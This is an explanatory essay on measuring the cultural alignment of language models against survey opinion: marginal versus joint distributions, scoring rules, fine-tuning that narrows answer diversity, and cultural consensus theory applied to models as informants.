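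The gains were largest where a country differs from the English-speaking world in well-known ways. Three of the four models improved most on Jordan. The models improved more on questions about religion and science than on questions about trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 missed China's unusually high trust. GPT-5.4 improved by only 0.010 on Great Britain, and Qwen3 moved further from the answers of Britain, Canada and the United States when it tried to predict them. The researchers conclude that models have a coarse but useful picture of a culture and struggle with finer differences between similar countries. The same pattern would appear if the models relied on stereotypes that happen to shift their answers in the right direction on religion.

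However, this experiment can't show whether a model reproduces a spread of opinion. The researchers report 21,008 answers, which is exactly 101 questions times 13 slices times 16 pairings of model and prompt. Each model therefore gave one answer per question, slice and prompt, and the score compares that answer with a whole population, which no single answer can match when opinion is divided. In the invented country, with A, B and C evenly spaced from 0 to 1, the best answer is A, and its gap is still 0.25, because 30% of people are half the scale away and 10% are the whole scale away. A gap of 0.270 could thus be poor or nearly as good as a single answer allows, depending on how divided the countries are. The table does show whether naming a country moves a model's answer in the right direction.

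### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Testing the spread itself requires many answers per question or a direct request for percentages, and the two can give very different results. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared three methods on political questions, questions from GlobalOpinionQA and people's interest in reading particular books. They read off the probabilities of the answer letters, which is what a random draw would use. They had the model write out 30 answers in a row, much like a simulated panel. And they asked it to state percentages. The error is the share of answers that would have to change for the model's distribution to match the human one:

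| Method | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Stated percentages | 0.229 | 0.226 |
| 30 answers in a row | 0.278 | 0.325 |
| Probabilities of the answer letters | 0.550 | not reported |

Giving every option the same share, which requires no knowledge of the people, produces an error of 0.363. GPT-4's error was much lower than this when it stated percentages, but it did far worse when the team read its probabilities. Meister and colleagues call the difference between the first two rows the knowledge-to-simulation gap. The gap ranged from 9% extra error for GPT-3.5 to 44% for Claude 3 Opus.

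Part of the gap arises because the sequence is short. Even 30 perfect draws from the true distribution would have an average error of 0.115. But a test with a biased coin points to a real weakness in the model's probabilities. The team told the model how often the coin landed heads, but the probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were still badly wrong. The percentages it stated and the sequences it wrote out were much closer.

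Newer models still have trouble drawing at random. Zhao, Du and Wang (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players*, asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, for 1,000 random numbers from each of 15 distributions, one of them a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. When the team requested each number in a separate conversation, ten models failed the statistical test on all 15 distributions. When a model wrote all 1,000 numbers in one reply, the median pass rate was 7%, or about one distribution in 15.

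This test is stricter than cultural alignment needs. With 1,000 draws, a model that split 65/27/8 in the invented country would fail it, though few people would call that a serious misrepresentation of 60/30/10. But some models miss by much more. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, told models to choose one of four computer servers to inspect, each with equal probability, and repeated the request in 1,024 separate calls. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash each had one server that it chose only about once in a thousand calls, instead of once in four.

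The reason is that a language model doesn't make random choices itself. It calculates a probability for each possible next word or word fragment, and separate software draws one. To answer A 60% of the time, the model has to give A a probability of exactly 60% when the software draws. This is harder if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because the reasoning may already have settled on A, and then the draw can only produce A. The model also has no memory of other conversations, so it can't correct for having said A too often. When Gu and colleagues showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its earlier choices, its draws from ten equally likely digits became reasonably accurate.

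The order of the options also affects which one a model chooses. When asked to choose evenly among left, right, up, down and fire, models favoured "up", but when the researchers moved "up" to the front of the list, the models favoured "left" and "right" instead. Survey questions also list their options in some order, so a model's random draw could partly reflect that order.

Later training seems to make the problem worse. When asked for a random digit, the reasoning version of OLMo 3, an open model, put 69% of its probability on 3. The base version, which had learned only to continue text, gave every digit between 6% and 14%. This fits with Sorensen and colleagues' point that learning to predict text rewards a model for matching how often people say different things. They present evidence that then training it to be a helpful assistant may undo some of this.

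None of this is a strong objection to the spread as a target, because developers can work around it. Gu and colleagues found that leading models can turn a random number supplied to them into a draw from the intended distribution. A simpler fix, which Meister and colleagues mention, is to have the model state the percentages and ordinary software draw the answers. The draws are then as accurate as the percentages, but even the best model in Meister and colleagues' comparison stated percentages that put more than a fifth of the answers in the wrong place.

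Simulated panels have a different problem: their members agree too much. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting how people play economic games and answer personality questionnaires. It compared the standard deviation of the predictions, or how far they spread around their mean, with that of real people's responses. Claude Opus 5 reproduced 53% of the human spread, GPT-5.6 Sol 63% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 70%. Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, reproduced 93%. Yet Claude Opus 5 ranked first of the 20 at predicting individuals, and Centaur ranked 18th.

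Good guesses about individuals may be part of the cause. Suppose 60% of every age group and of both sexes in a country say yes to a question. The best guess for any one person is yes, so a panel simulated from best guesses would all answer yes. A developer who rewards a model for guessing each simulated person correctly can therefore get the modal answer again. These tasks concern games and personality rather than national values, so the percentages may not apply to the World Values Survey, but the reasoning about best guesses does.

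Further training can widen the spread of a model's answers. Huang and colleagues trained two open models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour. The models' match with human distributions improved by 46% to 63%, while their predictions of individuals improved by 4% to 12%. In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) also found that training can make models match human distributions, including on new questions from the same domain. Improvement on other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training domain, and some models got worse in unexpected ways, such as losing creative ability.

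Training can also shift the error onto other people. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* reports a test with 63 simulated personas from the United States, Poland and China, each defined by country, sex, age and education. The researchers further trained Bielik, a Polish model, on the five personas it represented worst. The overall mismatch fell by 16.8%, and the model's match with all five improved. But the worst-represented personas changed from Americans to elderly Chinese people, which the average alone would not show.

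### Why the right percentages can still be wrong about people

Suppose a model overcomes all these problems and gets the percentages right on every question. It can still describe a population that doesn't exist. Take two yes-or-no questions, on each of which a country splits 50/50:

| Answers to the two questions | Two opposed camps | No camps |
|---|---|---|
| Yes to both | 50% | 25% |
| Yes, then no | 0% | 25% |
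| No, then yes | 0% | 25% |
| No to both | 50% | 25% |

The two countries have identical marginal distributions but very different joint distributions, which give the share of people who hold each combination of answers. In the first country, you can tell someone's view on one question from their view on the other, and politics may well be bitter. In the second, the two views are unrelated, so two people who disagree on one question have an even chance of agreeing on the other.

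A model that draws each answer separately always produces the second country, even when it is supposed to represent the first. Half of its simulated people then hold a combination of answers that nobody in the first country holds. With ten such questions there are 1,024 possible combinations, and the two camps together would include only about 0.2% of the simulated people.

How much the percentages leave open depends on how one-sided they are. If a share *p* of people say yes to one question and a share *q* say yes to another, the share who say yes to both must lie between two limits:

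max(0, p + q − 1) ≤ P(yes to both) ≤ min(p, q)

When two questions each split 50/50, the share of people who hold a given pair of views can be anywhere from 0% to 50%. In Indonesia, where 92% of people call affairs unacceptable and 93% say the same of homosexuality, between 85% and 92% must hold both views. Marginal percentages are therefore a fairly reliable summary of a country that largely agrees, but a poor one where opinion is divided, which is where matching the spread was supposed to improve on matching the most common answer.

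In the budget example, "yes" has two thirds of the votes on each of the three questions. A model that draws each answer separately answers yes to all three with probability (2/3)³, so about 30% of its conversations describe a budget that can't work. In total, about 56% contain a combination of answers that no group in the country holds.

A model that matched the joint distribution would avoid this. It could draw one real group's outlook at the start of each conversation and keep to it, so its answers would be as consistent as that group's. This is an advantage over giving the most common answer to each question, which describes the unworkable budget every time. But it doesn't help a user who wants to know how opinion divides across the country, since they would still see only one outlook per conversation.

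Two studies from 2026 test whether models reproduce the links between answers to different questions, and both suggest that matching single questions is a poor guide to this. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of making Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, answer 193 World Values Survey questions like members of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives. One was to describe the group in the prompt. The other was to use OpinionGPT, a set of versions of the model, each trained further on Reddit posts by members of one group. They collected 500 answers per question from each version.

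For every pair of questions with ordered answers, the team calculated whether groups with a higher average on one also had a higher average on the other. They then correlated each model's links with the human ones, so a model that reproduced the human pattern exactly would score 1. Two random halves of the human data scored 0.999 against each other, and shuffled data scored about zero. OpinionGPT scored 0.090 and the prompted model 0.158. After the team merged the questions into 12 broad topics, the scores were −0.018 and 0.240.

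OpinionGPT matched the percentages on single questions better than the prompted model did, but it matched the links less well. Its answers were also often more varied than the real group's, whereas the prompted model's were less varied. A researcher who looked only at single questions would have preferred OpinionGPT and missed its weakness on the links.

This evidence has two weaknesses. Phi-3 is a small model, well behind the leading ones, and averages over ten groups don't show which combinations of opinions individuals hold. If every group contained the same two camps in equal numbers, the groups would all have the same averages and the measure would show no links between answers, even though each person's answers were tightly linked. Williams and colleagues suggest instead having the model answer the whole survey as one person, with each answer depending on the earlier ones.

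Libovický asked each model 143 questions in a single conversation, repeated the conversation many times and treated each one as a respondent. For each model and each country's population, he calculated how strongly the answers to every pair of questions were related, then measured the distance between the model's set of relationships and the country's. Between human populations, this distance ranged from 0.64, for China and Iran, to 0.95, for the United States and Iran.

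The Mistral model with reasoning and random replies, which had come so close to American averages, was 1.62 away from the Americans on this measure. The links between its answers were much stronger than people's, at 2.80 overall against about 1.66. Each conversation may have produced an unrealistically consistent person, whose views all follow from a few principles. Or some conversations may have produced mostly high numbers and others mostly low ones, which would also link unrelated questions. Llama 3 was further from American averages on single questions, but its links had about the same overall strength as people's, at 1.70. It was still 1.29 away from the Americans, further than any two of the human populations were from each other, so many of its links must have joined the wrong questions.

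## How the scoring rule decides which target a model learns

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a model's answers and people's answers into a number. Under each rule, some answer earns the best score. A developer who trains a model to raise its score, or keeps the best-scoring of several versions, moves the model towards that answer. Choosing a rule therefore means choosing a target, even if researchers regard the rule as a technical detail.

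### What each rule rewards

Suppose a model has to give one answer, and a researcher compares it with the answer of a randomly chosen resident.

Exact match gives one point if the two answers are the same and none otherwise. The modal answer scores best under this rule because it matches the most people, which is also the agreement argument for choosing it.

Absolute distance counts the steps between the model's answer and a person's on an ordered scale, and a lower score is better. If the model's answer moves from A to B, it gets one step closer to everyone who chose B or C and one step further from everyone who chose A. The move lowers the score only if more than half of the people chose B or beyond. The same is true of every further step, so the best answer is the median, which has no more than half of the people on either side of it.

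Squared distance multiplies each gap by itself, so a miss of two steps costs four times as much as a miss of one. If a share p_i of people chose the option numbered x_i, the average penalty for an answer *a* is:

Σ p_i (a − x_i)²

The penalty is smallest where its slope, 2 Σ p_i (a − x_i), is zero. Since the shares add up to 1, the slope is zero at a = Σ p_i x_i, the mean.

The rules can favour different answers in the same country. If opinion splits 45/30/25 between A, B and C, the scores are:

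| Model's answer | Exact match (higher is better) | Absolute distance (lower is better) | Squared distance (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.45 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.25 | 1.20 | 2.10 |

Exact match favours A, and the other two rules favour B. If the model could answer with any number, squared distance would favour the mean, 1.8.

Forecasters have the same problem. In *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, Gneiting (2009) compared three forecasters in a simulation of 100,000 daily forecasts of a volatile asset price. One knew how the prices arose and gave the true mean each day, another always said 5, and the third always said 0.05. The informed forecaster easily had the lowest squared error. The one who always said 0.05 had the lowest absolute error, 0.96 against the informed forecaster's 0.97, because the mean was well above the median. When the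 scoring rule divided each error by the forecast, the one who always said 5 did best. Gneiting argues that a forecaster needs to know either the scoring rule or the quantity wanted, such as the mean. A prompt like "How would someone from X respond?" doesn't tell the model either of these.

None of these rules rewards a model for knowing how large the minorities are, but the log score does. The model gives each option a probability q_o, and if the person's answer is *o*, it earns log q_o. Its average score is:

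Σ p_o log q_o

Suppose p is the share of the population that chooses an option and q is the probability the model gives it. If the model moves a small amount of probability from option A to option B, its average log score changes in proportion to p_B/q_B − p_A/q_A. The move raises the score whenever B has the larger ratio, so the score can be at its highest only when the ratio is the same for every option. The population's shares and the model's probabilities each add up to 1, so that ratio must be 1, and the model scores best when its probabilities equal the population's real shares.

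*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper if only a forecast of the true distribution earns the best expected score. The log score is strictly proper, and the forecasting site Metaculus bases all its scores on it, according to Alignment Forum's *Scoring Rules*. Language models also learn to predict text with the log score. A model trained on one person's answer at a time can therefore learn the spread of opinion without anyone tabulating it first.

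Even a model that reports probabilities can learn to give only the most common answer. If its score were q_o instead of log q_o, its average score would be Σ p_o q_o, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on that answer.

### Comparing whole distributions

Many studies compare the model's distribution with the country's directly. The score that Durmus and colleagues used for GlobalOpinionQA is 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. To calculate this distance between two distributions P and Q, one first averages them into a mixture M and then measures how far each is from it:

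M = (P + Q) / 2

JS divergence = ½ Σ P log₂(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log₂(Q/M)

JS distance = √(JS divergence)

In the 60/30/10 country, a model that always says A has the distribution 100/0/0, and the mixture is 80/15/5. The two sums are 0.151 and 0.322. The divergence is their average, 0.236, and the distance is the square root of that, 0.486, so the model scores 0.51. A model that gives each option an equal chance has a distance of 0.276 and scores 0.72.

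Earth mover's distance, also called 1-Wasserstein distance, treats the two distributions as piles of earth spread over the options. It is the least work that would turn one pile into the other, where work means the amount of earth times the number of steps it travels. If F(j) is the share of people at option *j* or below, then for *k* options:

W(P, Q) = Σ |F_P(j) − F_Q(j)|, summed over j = 1 to k − 1

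Dividing by k − 1 puts the result between 0 and 1. For the model that always outputs A, the gaps are 0.4 and 0.1, so W is 0.5 and the scaled distance is 0.25.

The same three models look very different under three rules:

| Model in the 60/30/10 country | Exact match | 1 − Jensen-Shannon distance | 1 − earth mover's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says A | 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| Gives A, B and C equal chances | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.75 |
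| Gives A, B and C chances of 60/30/10 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The model that always says A scores much better on exact match than the one that guesses blindly. The blind guesser scores better on Jensen-Shannon distance, though it has no information about the country, and the two tie on earth mover's distance. Durmus and colleagues describe their method as agnostic about the choice of metric. The procedure does work with any similarity score, but changing the score may change how models rank.

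Jensen-Shannon distance and earth mover's distance are both zero only when the model's distribution of answers is identical to the population's, so a model scores best on either by matching the full spread of opinion. If the model gives only one answer, it scores best with the mode on Jensen-Shannon distance and with the median on earth mover's distance. A study that takes only the model's most likely reply and then applies a distance between distributions therefore rewards a single answer rather than the full spread.

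Small differences in the formula also change the scores. Using natural logarithms instead of base 2 changes the scores of 0.51 and 0.72 to 0.60 and 0.77. Keeping base 2 but removing the square root gives 0.76 and 0.92. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) uses the divergence with natural logarithms for some results, the divergence with base 2 for another and the distance for others, and labels each. Without such labels, scores from different papers can't be compared.

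The main reason to prefer earth mover's distance is that Jensen-Shannon distance ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country says "agree strongly", a model that always says "agree" and one that always says "disagree strongly" both get the worst possible Jensen-Shannon score. Earth mover's distance rates the first model as much closer to the country. But it needs a number for each option, and *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that options can have a meaningful order without being evenly spaced. That study averages the two distances with equal weight. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025), which tests the programs that grade a chatbot's replies during training, uses Jensen-Shannon distance for unordered options and earth mover's distance for ordered ones. This seems better than averaging, which can hide a disagreement between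 the two distances. *Mind the Gap* (2026), on public opinion in Asia, reports both kinds of measure separately, so readers can see whether a result depends on the choice between them.

The choice of distance measure also matters with real models. In *Emulate or Estimate?*, Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026) had three base models and their chat versions answer 59 Pew questions about the American economy as individual respondents. They compared the resulting spread with the real one using earth mover's distance and total variation distance, which is the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. Averaged over seven groups of Americans, the largest base model, from the OLMo 3 family, had a total variation distance of 0.274, slightly worse than the 0.271 of a uniform guess. Its earth mover's distance, not scaled to 1, was clearly better than the guess's, at 0.443 against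 0.582. Across all groups, the three base models beat the guess in 20 of 21 comparisons on earth mover's distance but in only 11 on total variation. Their errors tended to fall on neighbouring options, and only earth mover's distance penalises such errors less than more distant ones.

All three chat versions did worse than the uniform guess on total variation, with errors between 0.372 and 0.458. Their answers may still have contained some information about American opinion, because even a model that always gives the majority answer can do worse than the uniform guess on this measure. In the 60/30/10 country, such a model would have an error of 0.40, compared with 0.27 for the uniform guess.

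### Scoring against individual people

*Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (AlKhamissi et al., 2024) compared models with individual respondents instead of national percentages. The study paired 303 Egyptians with 303 Americans from the World Values Survey, matching them by sex, age, social class, education and marital status. Each model answered 30 questions in the role of each person. For every wording of a question, the researchers sampled five replies and kept the most frequent one.

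Their hard metric is exact match, the share of answers identical to the real respondent's. Their soft metric gives partial credit on ordered questions. If the model's answer is ŷ, the person's is y and the question has *k* options, the credit is:

1 − |ŷ − y| / (k − 1)

On a four-option question, an answer that is one step off earns two thirds of a point, and one that is two steps off earns one third. Unordered questions and "don't know" answers are scored by exact match.

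Both metrics use individuals, so they reward a model for distinguishing between different kinds of people, such as young graduates and older workers. But among people who share the same description, the hard metric rewards only the most common answer, and on ordered questions the soft metric rewards only the median. Keeping only the most frequent of five replies also removes much of the model's variation before scoring.

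The two metrics rank the four models differently on Egypt. These are the averages over prompts in English and Arabic:

| Model | Soft metric | Hard metric |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.61 | 25.99 |
| AceGPT-Chat | 47.82 | 29.72 |
| LLaMA-2-Chat | 46.31 | 24.48 |
| mT0-XXL | 45.92 | 27.93 |

GPT-3.5 ranks first on the soft metric and third on the hard one, while mT0-XXL ranks last on the soft metric and second on the hard one. AlKhamissi and colleagues conclude that all four models match Americans better than Egyptians. The soft scores support this, but on the hard metric AceGPT-Chat, which has extra training in Arabic, scores lower for the United States (27.69) than for Egypt.

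The way they filtered the data also affects the target. To test whether models can tell the two cultures apart, they dropped a question for any matched pair of people who gave the same answer. Suppose the 60/30/10 country is paired with one that splits 80/10/10, and the paired people's answers are otherwise unrelated. Of every 100 people in the first country, 60 say A, but 48 of them have a partner who also says A, so only 12 remain. Of the 30 who say B, 27 remain. The best answer under exact match is now B, although twice as many people in that country say A. The filter favours answers that are distinctive of a country over answers that are common there. In their data, it widened GPT-3.5's hard-metric gap between the countries, each tested in its main language, from 8.6 points to 11.7.

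### What happened when researchers trained on survey answers

*Aligned but Flattened*, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, tests what training on such answers does to a model. The team used six small open models with 4 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They trained them with supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on prompts paired with desired replies. Each of the 24,324 examples paired a description of a respondent and a survey question with that person's answer. The examples covered 14 countries, ranging from the United States and Australia to Bolivia, Nigeria and Tajikistan. A second version of the training set left out the American and Australian examples.

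Alignment scores rose, but the models' diversity score fell below 11, against 37.9 for people. The models also used fewer of the available options, as the figures for the full training set show:

| Model | Options used per question, before | After | Matches most common human answer, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.48 | 1.07 | 40.9% | 47.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2.66 | 1.06 | 40.6% | 55.6% |
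| Qwen3 4B | 2.39 | 1.42 | 38.5% | 52.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.64 | 1.19 | 40.2% | 54.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.31 | 1.65 | 41.6% | 56.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 2.06 | 1.51 | 40.8% | 57.7% |
| People | 3.61 | | 50.0% | |

This seems puzzling because supervised fine-tuning ordinarily uses the log score, which rewards a model for matching the full spread. The test may explain much of this, because Zhang and colleagues set the models to return their most likely reply every time. With that setting, even a perfectly trained model would look as uniform as a panel simulated from best guesses. The models could therefore have learned the spread better even though their replies showed less of it.

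The untrained models took the same test and used more than two options per question, so training changed how the models responded to personas. Some of the variety lost in training may not have been realistic. Grief-Albert and colleagues found that chat models exaggerate the differences between American groups about twofold, and a model that stops exaggerating will give more personas the same answer. Sampling many replies per persona, or reading the probabilities directly, would show how much real variety disappeared.

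The trained models almost always gave the same answer to a given question, but they matched the most common human answer only 48% to 58% of the time. This only partly supports Zhang and colleagues' claim that the models anchor to the majority.

### The question about trusting foreigners

One example shows this clearly. Asked how much they trust people of another nationality, 53.8% of people said "trust somewhat", 26.9% "do not trust very much" and 15.4% "do not trust at all", which leaves about 4% for "trust completely". Nearly all the trained models said "do not trust very much" every time. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a retreat to a moderately conservative position that has most human opinion close by. Comparing the two answers under several rules tests whether any of them would reward such a retreat:

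| Rule | Trust somewhat | Do not trust very much |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match (higher is better) | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Soft metric (higher is better) | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| Squared distance (lower is better) | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Share of people within one step (higher is better) | 0.85 | 0.96 |

"Trust somewhat" is both the mode and the median, so exact match and the soft metric both favour it. Training with the log score and then taking the likeliest reply would also favour it. Squared distance favours the models' answer, the third option, because the mean is 2.54 on a scale from 1 to 4, slightly closer to 3 than to 2. A rule that accepted any answer within one step would favour the third option more strongly. But supervised fine-tuning uses neither of these last two rules, so the derivation explains why a model might collapse onto one answer but not why it collapsed onto this one.

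The models may have made little use of the country in the prompt. If distrust was the most common answer to this question across the 14 countries combined, a model that ignored the country would give that answer for all of them. A habit of picking the third option is unlikely to be the cause, because 28.5% of the training answers to four-option questions were second options and 28.1% were third options. Counts for this question alone would show which explanation is right, but the published counts combine all the four-option questions.

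Zhang and colleagues suggest that models collapse to the same answer for everyone because training compresses cultural information into too few dimensions, and the less prominent views are lost. For each question, they recorded the 100 most active units in every layer. In most settings, fewer than 10% of the units that were most active before training remained so afterwards, and relatively few new units joined them. They note that this is not a causal test. The narrowing could instead be an effect of the collapse, since a model that gives everyone the same answer might use fewer units.

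They also tested only supervised fine-tuning on multiple-choice questions. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for generating good replies. If the reward were one point for matching a respondent's answer, the derivation predicts that training itself would push the model towards the most common answer, whereas the log score pushes it towards the full spread of answers. This experiment doesn't show how strong that push would be, or what would happen in open conversation.

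### Difference between countries and spread within them

The diversity score in *Aligned but Flattened* measures how much a model's answers differ from country to country. It does not measure how much people within a country disagree, and a model can do well on one and badly on the other. Suppose 60% of one country and 40% of another say yes to a question:

| | Gap between the countries | Spread within each country |
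|---|---|---|
| People | 20 points | 60/40 and 40/60 |
| Model that gives each country's most common answer | 100 points | none |
| Model that gives yes and no equal chances | 0 points | 50/50 in both |

The model that gives each country's most common answer makes the countries look like opposites, while the model that gives every answer an equal chance shows plenty of disagreement but makes the countries identical. Learning each country's most common answer would therefore raise a score for differences between countries where those answers differ, and lower it only where they are the same. A fall below 11 suggests that the trained models gave the same answer for many of the countries, which is a different failure from hiding the minority in each.

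As with the Polish model Bielik, the average improved but alignment fell for some groups. For the worst-matched group of Nigerians, Qwen2.5's alignment fell from 51.5 to 37.6 after training. Three of the six models matched this group better after training on the full set, although Zhang and colleagues describe such losses as occurring across all the model families. All six got worse only when the training set excluded American and Australian answers.

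## Majority opinion and shared norms are different things

All the targets so far come from adding up private answers. A shared norm, by contrast, is a rule that people expect one another to know and follow. A guest at an Indian dinner may see nothing wrong with eating with the left hand but still know that the others expect people to use the right hand. A poll on whether left-handed eating is wrong could split 50/50 even if everyone at the table followed the rule.

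Many anthropologists think of culture as shared knowledge. Ward Goodenough argued that culture must consist of knowledge because people have to learn it, and Roy D'Andrade described it as a shared pool of information. On this view, culture includes a rule but not the share of people who like it, which is a fact about the population. A model could therefore estimate that share correctly and still give wrong answers about how to behave at dinner.

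Survey researchers can reasonably reply that nobody can observe an expectation directly, and that the alternative to asking many people the same question has often been to trust one observer. Margaret Mead and Derek Freeman gave conflicting accounts of Samoa, as Robert Redfield and Oscar Lewis did of the Mexican village of Tepoztlán. A survey at least has a published questionnaire and a known sample, and another team can repeat it. Opinions are also some evidence of norms, since a rule that nearly everyone disliked would probably not last.

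Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, drew on both sides. They used questionnaires, but treated each answer as a person's possibly mistaken report of what the group shares. Their method is called cultural consensus theory.

### Getting an answer key from agreement

A teacher marks an exam against a list of correct answers. An anthropologist who asks villagers which diseases are contagious has no such list, and some villagers know more than others. The theory works out both the list and each person's knowledge from the pattern of agreement. Tennis players agree about the rules of tennis more than other people do, because those who know an answer all say the same thing, while the rest guess. The theory makes three assumptions:

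- One answer key applies to everyone in the sample.
- People answer independently, so two of them agree only because both know the answer or by luck.
- The questions are equally difficult, so each person has a single level of knowledge for the whole questionnaire.

Person *i*'s competence, D_i, is the probability that they know the answer to a question. Otherwise they guess among the *L* options. Two people give the same answer if both know it, which has probability D_i D_j. If either is guessing, they still match with probability 1/L. Their rate of agreement is therefore:

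M_ij = D_i D_j + (1 − D_i D_j)/L

Solving for the product of the two competences gives their agreement corrected for guessing:

A_ij = D_i D_j = (L M_ij − 1)/(L − 1)

One pair of people gives one equation with two unknowns, but three people give three equations with three unknowns. Multiplying the first person's agreement with each of the other two, then dividing by the agreement between those two, leaves only the first person's competence:

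D_1² = A_12 A_13 / A_23

With more people there are more equations than unknowns, and a computer finds the competences that fit best.

The answer key then comes from a weighted vote. On true-or-false questions, the vote of a person with competence D_i has weight ln[(1 + D_i)/(1 − D_i)], which is 2.20 for a competence of 0.8 and 0.41 for a competence of 0.2. One well-informed person therefore outvotes five poorly informed ones. This differs from taking the modal answer, which counts everyone equally.

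Romney and colleagues tried the method on 41 students and 40 general-knowledge questions, where they could check the results. The competences they inferred from agreement correlated at 0.93 with the students' actual scores, and the answer key they inferred was right on 39 of the 40 questions. On the other question, most students wrongly believed that an actor called Burton had starred in *Spartacus*. If the question had been about the customs of those 41 students, no outside authority could have said that the majority was wrong.

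### One culture or two camps

The method always produces an answer key, even for people who have no culture in common. The same agreement figures can reveal this problem. Suppose four people in an invented town answer 100 true-or-false questions about how one should behave there. Each has a competence of 0.8, so any two of them give the same answer to about 82 questions, and their corrected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64:

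| One culture | Ana | Luis | Marta | Pedro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Luis | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Marta | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Pedro | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 1 |

An eigenvalue measures how much of the agreement in such a table follows one pattern. The main pattern here is that everyone agrees with everyone else, and its eigenvalue is the sum of any row, 1 + 3 × 0.64 = 2.92. The other three eigenvalues reflect individual quirks and guesses, and each is 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The first eigenvalue is about eight times the second.

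Now suppose that Ana and Luis follow one set of rules, Marta and Pedro follow another, and the two sets coincide on only half the questions. People from different camps then agree about as often as coin tosses would, so their corrected agreement is zero:

| Two camps | Ana | Luis | Marta | Pedro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.64 | 0 | 0 |
| Luis | 0.64 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Marta | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
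| Pedro | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 1 |

In the second town, the pattern in which everyone agrees has an eigenvalue of only 1.64, the same as the pattern that sets Ana and Luis against Marta and Pedro, so the ratio is 1. Romney and colleagues wanted the first eigenvalue to be several times the second. Researchers now commonly require a ratio of about 3, the threshold in *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), which only the first town meets.

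The ratio isn't sufficient by itself. If the camps had opposite rules on every question, agreement between them would be −0.64 and the ratio would return to eight, even though the main pattern would be the conflict between the camps. Romney and colleagues therefore also required everyone to have a positive score on the first pattern.

The test is also fairly lenient. When many people are split into two equal camps that share a proportion *a* of their rules, the ratio approaches a/(1 − a), which is above 3 whenever *a* is above three quarters. A country could therefore pass even if its two halves followed opposite rules on a fifth of the questions. A pass shows that one answer key fits the questionnaire as a whole, but people may still be bitterly divided over a particular question.

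Weller's interviews in a Guatemalan town showed shared beliefs about which diseases are contagious, but not about which need "hot" or "cold" remedies. When 24 people sorted 27 diseases into contagious and not contagious, the first pattern accounted for 69% of the variation in their agreement and the second for 8%, so they clearly shared a set of beliefs. Many writers had taken the distinction between hot and cold remedies to be part of Latin American culture. But when 23 people said which remedies the diseases need, the first two patterns accounted for 23% and 20%, and 11 people had negative scores on the first. Romney and colleagues then tested whether the other 12 formed a culture of their own, but that group failed the test too.

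When a group fails the test, there is no single cultural answer for a model to match. The Guatemalan result shows that this can happen because the group has no shared belief at all, not only because it is split into two camps with different answers. In that case, a model that confidently lists which diseases "Guatemalans" treat with cold remedies is presenting a shared belief that doesn't exist.

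Groups may often lack a single shared answer key. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) analyzed 40 datasets with a version of cultural consensus theory that allows several answer keys, and a single key wasn't the best fit for any of them. The average was 4.82 cultures per dataset, although that count includes "cultures" with only one member.

### Ten models as informants

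In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor applied the theory to language models. They gave 146 World Values Survey questions in 12 subject areas to ten models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama and Qwen. They used six prompts for each model, which produced 60 sets of answers per country. Their single-culture countries were Japan, Armenia, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands, and their multi-culture ones were Colombia, Mexico, Malaysia, Peru and the United States.

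One answer key was worked out from each country's people and another from the models. Consensus consistency is the share of questions on which the two keys match after rounding. The difference in variance compares how strongly each group agrees internally. It is the share of agreement that the first pattern explains among the models, minus the same share among people. A positive figure means that the models agree with one another more than people do.

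Pothugunta and Lalor describe three kinds of result. In consensus inflation, the models give the same answers as people but agree on them more than people do. In a consensus gap, people agree with one another but the models don't. In a heterogeneity gap, the models agree with one another on answers that differ from people's.

| Subject | Result | Keys match, single-culture | Keys match, multi-culture | Difference in variance, single-culture | Difference in variance, multi-culture |
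|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corruption | Consensus inflation | 0.88 | 0.80 | +0.121 | +0.228 |
| Religious values | Consensus inflation | 0.80 | 1.00 | +0.176 | +0.167 |
| Happiness and well-being | Consensus gap (single-culture only) | 0.36 | 0.44 | −0.305 | −0.031 |
| Science and technology | Heterogeneity gap | 0.48 | 0.36 | +0.150 | +0.202 |
| Economic values | Heterogeneity gap | 0.32 | 0.28 | +0.082 | +0.139 |

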